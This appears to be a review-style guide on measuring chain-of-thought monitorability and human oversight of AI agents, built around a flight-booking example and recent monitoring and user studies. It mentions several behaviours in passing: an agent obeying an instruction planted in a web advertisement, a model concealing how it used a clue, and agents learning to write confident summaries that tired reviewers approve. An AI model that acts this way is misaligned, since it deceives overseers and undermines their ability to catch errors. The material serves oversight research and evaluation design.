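With hints, it is harder to say what the monitor should have caught. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. It would probably have solved some of those 80 anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 60 of them, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share that the monitor attributes to the hint by this figure and caps the result at 1. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 successes to the hint, the score is

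(48 / 80) / 0.75 = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that nobody knows which 60 successes the hint caused, because that would require knowing how each run would have ended without the hint. A monitor could score 0.8 by flagging some of the wrong runs. It could also score 1 by flagging all 80, so evaluators have to combine this score with specificity.

Chance can also make a hint look more effective than it is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) guards against this by using one set of responses to select the problems on which a hint had an effect and another set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems on which the hint looked effective only by chance.

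All these scores measure the model and its monitor together. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which how much seeing a model's reasoning helped varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt. In the flight example, a monitor that sees the reasoning "I will search for 21 May" but not the traveller's request cannot notice the error.

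### What reasoning adds to actions

To find out whether stated reasoning helps, an evaluator compares monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

| The monitor sees | What it has to work with before the payment |
|---|---|
| Request and actions | A search for 21 May, a fare, a booking summary |
| Request and reasoning | "The user wants to fly on 21 May" |
| Request, actions and reasoning | All of these, including whether the agent did what it wrote |

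A monitor can catch this mistake from the agent's actions alone. The reasoning would add more if the agent had searched for the right date but chosen an expensive fare because it followed an instruction in an advertisement on the page. Without the reasoning, the monitor might mistake the fare for an ordinary choice.

The comparison is fair only if all three monitors raise false alarms equally often. Suppose the monitor that sees only actions catches 60 of 100 harmful runs, and the monitor that sees both actions and reasoning catches 80, with each flagging 1% of harmless runs. Seeing the reasoning has raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points. If the second monitor instead flagged 5% of harmless runs, some of its gain could come from raising alarms more readily.

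Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish results with and without access to the reasoning. But the companies' tasks, conditions and measures differ too much to compare the gains from that access.

Young's experiment suggests how much a monitor can miss by reading only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. These are not detection rates, because a monitor might still recognise a suspicious answer that doesn't mention the hint.

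### Four properties that need separate evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties of stated reasoning and argue that researchers often use evidence for one to support claims about another.

| Property | Question | For the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the observer see the reasoning? | The supervisor receives the text |
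| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation? | The misreading in the text is what led to the search |
| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers isolate a small part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Changing one part of the network corrects the date |
| Behavioural monitorability | Does a monitor detect the behaviour better than a simple baseline? | A monitor picks out the runs with wrong dates |

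A model's reasoning may be only partly visible. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out doubts and corrections that a monitor would need.

Their first case study examined whether a failing monitor means that the reasoning is unfaithful. DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Simple classifiers could detect from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw, but classifiers given only the text did about as well, so this result alone proves little. The researchers then removed the pattern of activity associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns (p = 0.051). This is modest evidence that the stated step affected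 the verdict.

A jury of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, but it was right in only 42% of cases. It would have been right in 53% if it had called every analysis correct. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

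A human expert with the same information as the jury agreed moderately with the original human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. The jury evidently failed to use useful information it had. This comparison supports the argument better than the experiment on internal activity, which falls well short of establishing faithfulness.

The other case study examined whether a monitor's success shows that researchers understand the behaviour. A false claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer led DeepSeek-14B to give that answer on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor correctly sorted 22 selected cases by whether the answer had changed. But the monitor was also given the correct answer, and a rule using only the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the reasoning helped. With so few cases, the monitor's true accuracy could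 be as low as about 85%.

To look for the mechanism, Li and colleagues copied internal activity from a run without the expert's claim into a run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the hinted one. If m is 4 without the claim, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, R is 3/6, so the copying restored half of the lost preference. In seven tests, the researchers found no place in the model where copying clearly restored more in the changed cases than in the unchanged ones. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or their methods may have missed it. About 73% of the selected reasoning mentioned the expert, but this doesn't show that the text describes how the claim affected the answer.

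Li and colleagues want researchers who make claims about monitoring to state which links they tested and which they assumed. A university could use the expert study to justify flagging influenced answers on similar questions with the monitor, but not to justify showing students the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. Both case studies use small samples and fairly small models, so they show that one of these properties can be present without another, but not how often this happens.

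### When unfaithful reasoning is still informative

A model's stated reasoning can give a monitor useful evidence even when it is incomplete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks too complicated to do without one. A model would probably need the scratchpad to plan sabotage, though it doesn't need one to notice that a professor favours answer C.

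METR tested this by taking mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts and giving them clues to the answers, ranging from plain statements to puzzles. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out.

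A separate language model, OpenAI's o3, then had to detect which solutions relied on a clue. It received the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Models often failed to mention clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, but o3 still detected about 99% of the solutions that used them.

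This is strong evidence against dismissing stated reasoning because it fails a hint test. But the study's design may have made detection easier. The solutions with clues came from problems the model had never solved alone, and the others came from problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts, so the detector could have used difficulty to tell them apart. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

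The models in that experiment date from 2025, and evaluators need to repeat such tests on each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cost of alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful steps are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 steps, of which 100 are harmful, and it catches 95% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

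| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 100 × 0.95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 99,900 × 0.01 | 999 |
| All alarms | 95 + 999 | 1,094 |
| Share that are true | 95 / 1,094 | 8.7% |
| Review time at three minutes each | 1,094 × 3 = 3,282 minutes | About 55 hours |

The g-mean² score doesn't measure this workload. This monitor scores 0.94. A monitor with the same error rates as METR's detector would score slightly higher (0.993 × 0.962 = 0.96), but it would raise about 3,900 alarms on the same steps. Only 2.5% of those alarms would be true, and reviewing them all would take about 195 hours. An evaluator should therefore estimate how rare harmful steps are in real use and report the expected number of alarms.

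Reviewers also need to know why the monitor raised each alarm. If the alarm message is only "Possible departure from the user's goal", they have to read the run. They can check a more specific message in seconds, such as "The request says 12 May, but step 2 searched for 21 May", with links to both entries. If good explanations cut the time to dismiss a false alarm to one minute, and true alarms still take three minutes, total review time falls from 55 hours to about 21. But if misleading explanations cause reviewers to dismiss one true alarm in five, they stop 76 harmful steps instead of 95.

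Stated reasoning that helps the monitor can still mislead the reviewer. METR gives an invented example in which a model works through a clue but writes that the numbers came to it in a dream. A monitor can recognise the calculation and raise an alarm, but if the alarm includes only the claim about the dream, the reviewer gets a false account of where the answer came from. The alarm should therefore show evidence from the request and the agent's actions next to the agent's words.

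## Testing whether people can oversee an agent

An alarm with good evidence still fails if the reviewer looks at the evidence and misses the mistake. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator can give people runs with known errors and count the errors they catch. In an invented example, ten people each review 20 flight bookings using the ordinary trace, and ten others review the same bookings using a new interface. Eight of the bookings contain a mistake, such as a wrong date.

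| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Correct bookings wrongly rejected | 12 of 120 (10%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Average time per booking | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

People caught more errors with the new interface, but they also rejected three times as many correct bookings, so they may just have become more suspicious. The share of right verdicts fell from 78% to 74%.

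Time matters because people use agents to save effort, and a check that takes longer than booking the flight themselves defeats the purpose. Confidence matters most for the errors people miss, because a reviewer who feels sure will approve a wrong booking when an unsure one might have asked a colleague.

The evaluator also has to decide which stage of oversight to test. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. Most of the experiments below test only the review, but someone who is good at reviewing finished bookings may still be too slow to stop a payment before it goes through.

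### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three things that people might mean by oversight.

| Kind | Meaning | How to measure it | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness | The traveller feels sure that the booking is right |
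| Behavioural | What people visibly do to check | Logs of what they open, test and ask | The traveller opens the trace and adds up the price |
| Effective | Whether the checking finds and fixes the error | Share of known errors resolved | The traveller notices 21 May and changes the date |

A traveller who adds up the price but never looks at the date has the first two kinds without the third. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who gave similar accounts. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Counting how often people interact with an agent therefore doesn't show how well they oversee it.

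### Reviewing an agent that uses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its interface shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

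The researchers had participants run three tasks at once to see how people cope with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

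The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The failed pizza order shows that any trace can be inaccurate. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so strict marking doesn't explain the aquarium result. But everyone used the same interface, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to the trace. The study also shows how hard it can be to define an error. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

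### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Next, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished runs by hand and tested them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations justified the answer and linked each part to screenshots. The third display listed requirements and assumptions. For the flight, a requirement would be "the flight is on 12 May", and an assumption might be "the traveller doesn't mind changing planes".

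Participants could say that the agent's answer was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. The researchers counted the third reply as right on questions where they considered it justified. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
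|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9.0 minutes |

The list of requirements did best, but each display came with its own questions, and only two per display had wrong answers. The gap between 39% and 65% may therefore mean that the errors shown with the list were easier to find. People also spent the most time with the list and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra checking could have helped as much as the list itself.

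### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, but the mistake was in how the agent carried one out, and a short account leaves out that detail. For example, a flowchart of the flight booking would read "search for flights, choose a fare, review the summary, pay" whether the agent searched for 12 May or 21 May.

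A simple calculation shows how little a reasonable process proves. Suppose an agent is right in 70% of runs, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Among the runs that look reasonable, the share that are right is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.665 / 0.920 = 72%

A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should become only two percentage points more confident. They would learn much more by checking the date, because nearly all correct bookings would pass and all bookings with the wrong date would fail.

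The evidence shown to people could also mislead them. Someone who accepted a wrong answer explained that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But that evidence came from pages the agent had visited, so it couldn't include a better source that the agent never opened. One participant complained that citations made it hard to check the answer any other way.

People also used the process to find errors, so hiding it isn't the solution. One participant caught a mistake by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. Some people who saw the list of requirements felt lost because they couldn't tell how the items fitted into the run.

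### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements to the full trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new design. Half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes include a correction for small samples.

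| | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time on all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

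The study's most favourable result is that people spent less time on the errors they found when using the new design, but the interval for the time saved includes zero. They also gave two more correct verdicts out of 48. The paper's percentages and average ratings imply that people found the same number of errors with each display, 13 of 24, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new design.

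Confidence also became less informative. With the ordinary trace, people rated their confidence at 5.0 on average when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one. With the new design, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. Rechecking low-confidence approvals might have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but probably not with the new design. The averages for wrong acceptances are based on only 11 missed errors per design, so another study could find a smaller change.

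The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. This is realistic, since software that builds such a list from the trace could repeat the same false claims. The study may also understate the benefit of the new design, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves, which few people would do in daily life.

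### Defects that pass the checks

Programming makes it easier to establish what counts as an error. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, where the automatic checks failed with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

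Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions in which they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what people did in each case and found that they hadn't simply skipped the checking.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
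| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two resolved defects didn't follow this path. The largest drop was between making any check and making a relevant one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. Many participants instead reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

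Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. People also rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they resolved the defect (4.1 against 3.5 out of 5), but they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding the defect may have made them feel thorough. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

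Success rose with programming skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the overall rate of 39% applies to these particular defects and not to coding agents in general.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. An exact test gives p = 0.046, but only six people contributed to the 9%, and the two figures come from different participants. Fading attention also may not explain the drop, because people resolved 14 of 36 silent defects (39%) that came before the visible failure in their round. If the extra care had merely worn off, people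 should have returned to about that level. The paper's counts are also off by one, since its overall figure implies 14 resolved defects after a visible failure and these two groups contain 13. One more success in the smaller group would raise its rate from 9% to 18%.

### The argument that agents push people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argued that better habits alone won't fix these problems, because using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when the system fails.

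According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse in several ways. They produce more text than anyone can follow, and they ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, and people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire that skill. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent could also learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired reviewers approve them.

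The programming study supports part of this argument. Skilled programmers caught more defects, so a loss of skill would probably make oversight worse. But participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than those who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants and one session each, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about automation and other uses of AI but report no experiment of their own. To test their main claim directly, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with people who keep doing the work themselves.

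### Can better tools restore oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that poor tools are the problem and that clearer interfaces, targeted checks and better alarms would solve it. They recommend several such tools, but say that people still need the attention and skill to use them, and that no interface can correct a workload that exhausts reviewers.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for better interfaces. In the 96 web agent runs it examined, only about a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Its interface selects the pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place, so a user can correct a wrong location directly on the page. In a study, 14 people each checked four answers with this interface and four with the full trace and ordinary links. Half of the answers were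 wrong, and participants had to submit a correct answer rather than just spot the error.

| | Trace and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the submitted answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The evidence for a time saving is much stronger than in the Microsoft study (p < 0.001), but the difference in accuracy is not significant (p = 0.29). As in that study, people were faster and more confident, with little or no increase in the number of errors they dealt with. Zhang and colleagues don't break confidence down by whether people were right, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in confidence was justified. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions,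 not whether those actions were correct.

Interfaces can also show what is missing. If an agent answers from memory without opening a relevant page, HANSEL has no evidence pages to display, which is a sign that the user should be careful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking every claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", that no action in the log verified. One reason to try this kind of targeted help is that most people in the programming study were willing to check but often checked the wrong thing. Listing the requirements that no test has covered might help, though the study didn't try this.

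Participants got better at targeted checks during that study. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. In the second half they made extra checks about as often as before, but the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

Planning with the agent may prevent errors that people would struggle to catch later. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed. For example, a traveller who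 approves the plan "search for refundable flights on 12 May" may prevent the wrong search, but approving the plan doesn't make them better at noticing that the summary says 21 May instead.

People watching an agent live can miss some of its actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites with manipulative designs. The interface showed the agent's written plan next to the live screen. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. The paper concludes that oversight replaces some risks with new ones.

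Better alarms would direct people to the right moments, but only if the alarms are few enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that passing too many actions to a person can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. One filter sends the reviewer 50 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those, or about 7. Another sends 400 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the reviewer gets tired and catches only half, or 5. The paper also warns that an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests.

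Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's, or approve related actions in batches instead of one at a time. Software could handle checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining. Planting errors is a direct way to measure effective oversight, but it is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse the results to rate staff.

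### A protocol for testing an oversight interface

The steps below use the booking agent as an example. They assume that the evaluator has already chosen the number of participants and the statistical test, as in any other user study.

1. State who will oversee the agent, at what moment, and what the interface should improve. For example: "Travel staff who see the list of requirements before payment will stop more wrong bookings than staff who see the ordinary trace, without stopping more correct ones."

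2. Collect real runs of the agent, and plant errors only where natural ones are too rare. Include different kinds, such as a wrong date, a missing check, a better source that the agent never opened and a false claim in the agent's own summary. Some errors should pass every automatic check.

3. Fix the right verdict for each run in advance. Two people should label the runs independently and write down the assumptions behind their verdicts, so that participants aren't marked wrong for preferring another reasonable calculation. A small pilot will reveal errors that nearly everyone or nobody finds.

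4. Produce the interface's content with the software that will produce it in real use. If researchers write the summaries or place the ticks by hand, they test the design but not the product. Include some runs in which the interface itself is wrong, for example by showing a green tick next to the wrong date.

5. Show the same runs with each display, to different people or in a balanced order. One group should see the ordinary trace and another only the agent's final answer. Also measure how long people take to do the task without an agent, because this sets a limit on how much checking time is worthwhile.

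6. Let participants do what they could do at work. If they can stop a payment, run the agent on a copy of the website and record whether they intervene before step 5 of the booking, not just whether they spot the error afterwards. Score the correction separately, since some people will notice a mistake and fail to fix it.

7. Measure all three kinds of oversight. Ask for confidence and thoroughness before revealing any results, log what people open and test, and count the errors they resolve. For every missed error, record whether the person never looked, checked something irrelevant, or saw the evidence and misread it. These failures call for different repairs: a clearer prompt to check, a list of untested requirements, or a better explanation of the evidence.

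8. Report errors caught, correct runs rejected, time and confidence separately for each display. Give confidence for missed errors on its own, and compare it with confidence for runs that people rightly approved. If the two are equal, confidence can't tell a manager which approvals need a second look.

9. Include a long session in which errors are as rare as in real use, and vary how many correct runs come before each one. Then repeat the test with the same people after several weeks of normal work. A test with errors in half of the runs can show what alert reviewers are able to find, but not what they will find on an ordinary afternoon.

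10. Decide before the study what would justify using the interface. The travel company might require at least 10 percentage points more errors caught, no more than 2 points more correct bookings stopped, and no rise in confidence for missed errors. If the interface only saves time, the company can still adopt it, provided that the study was large enough to rule out a harmful drop in the number of errors caught.
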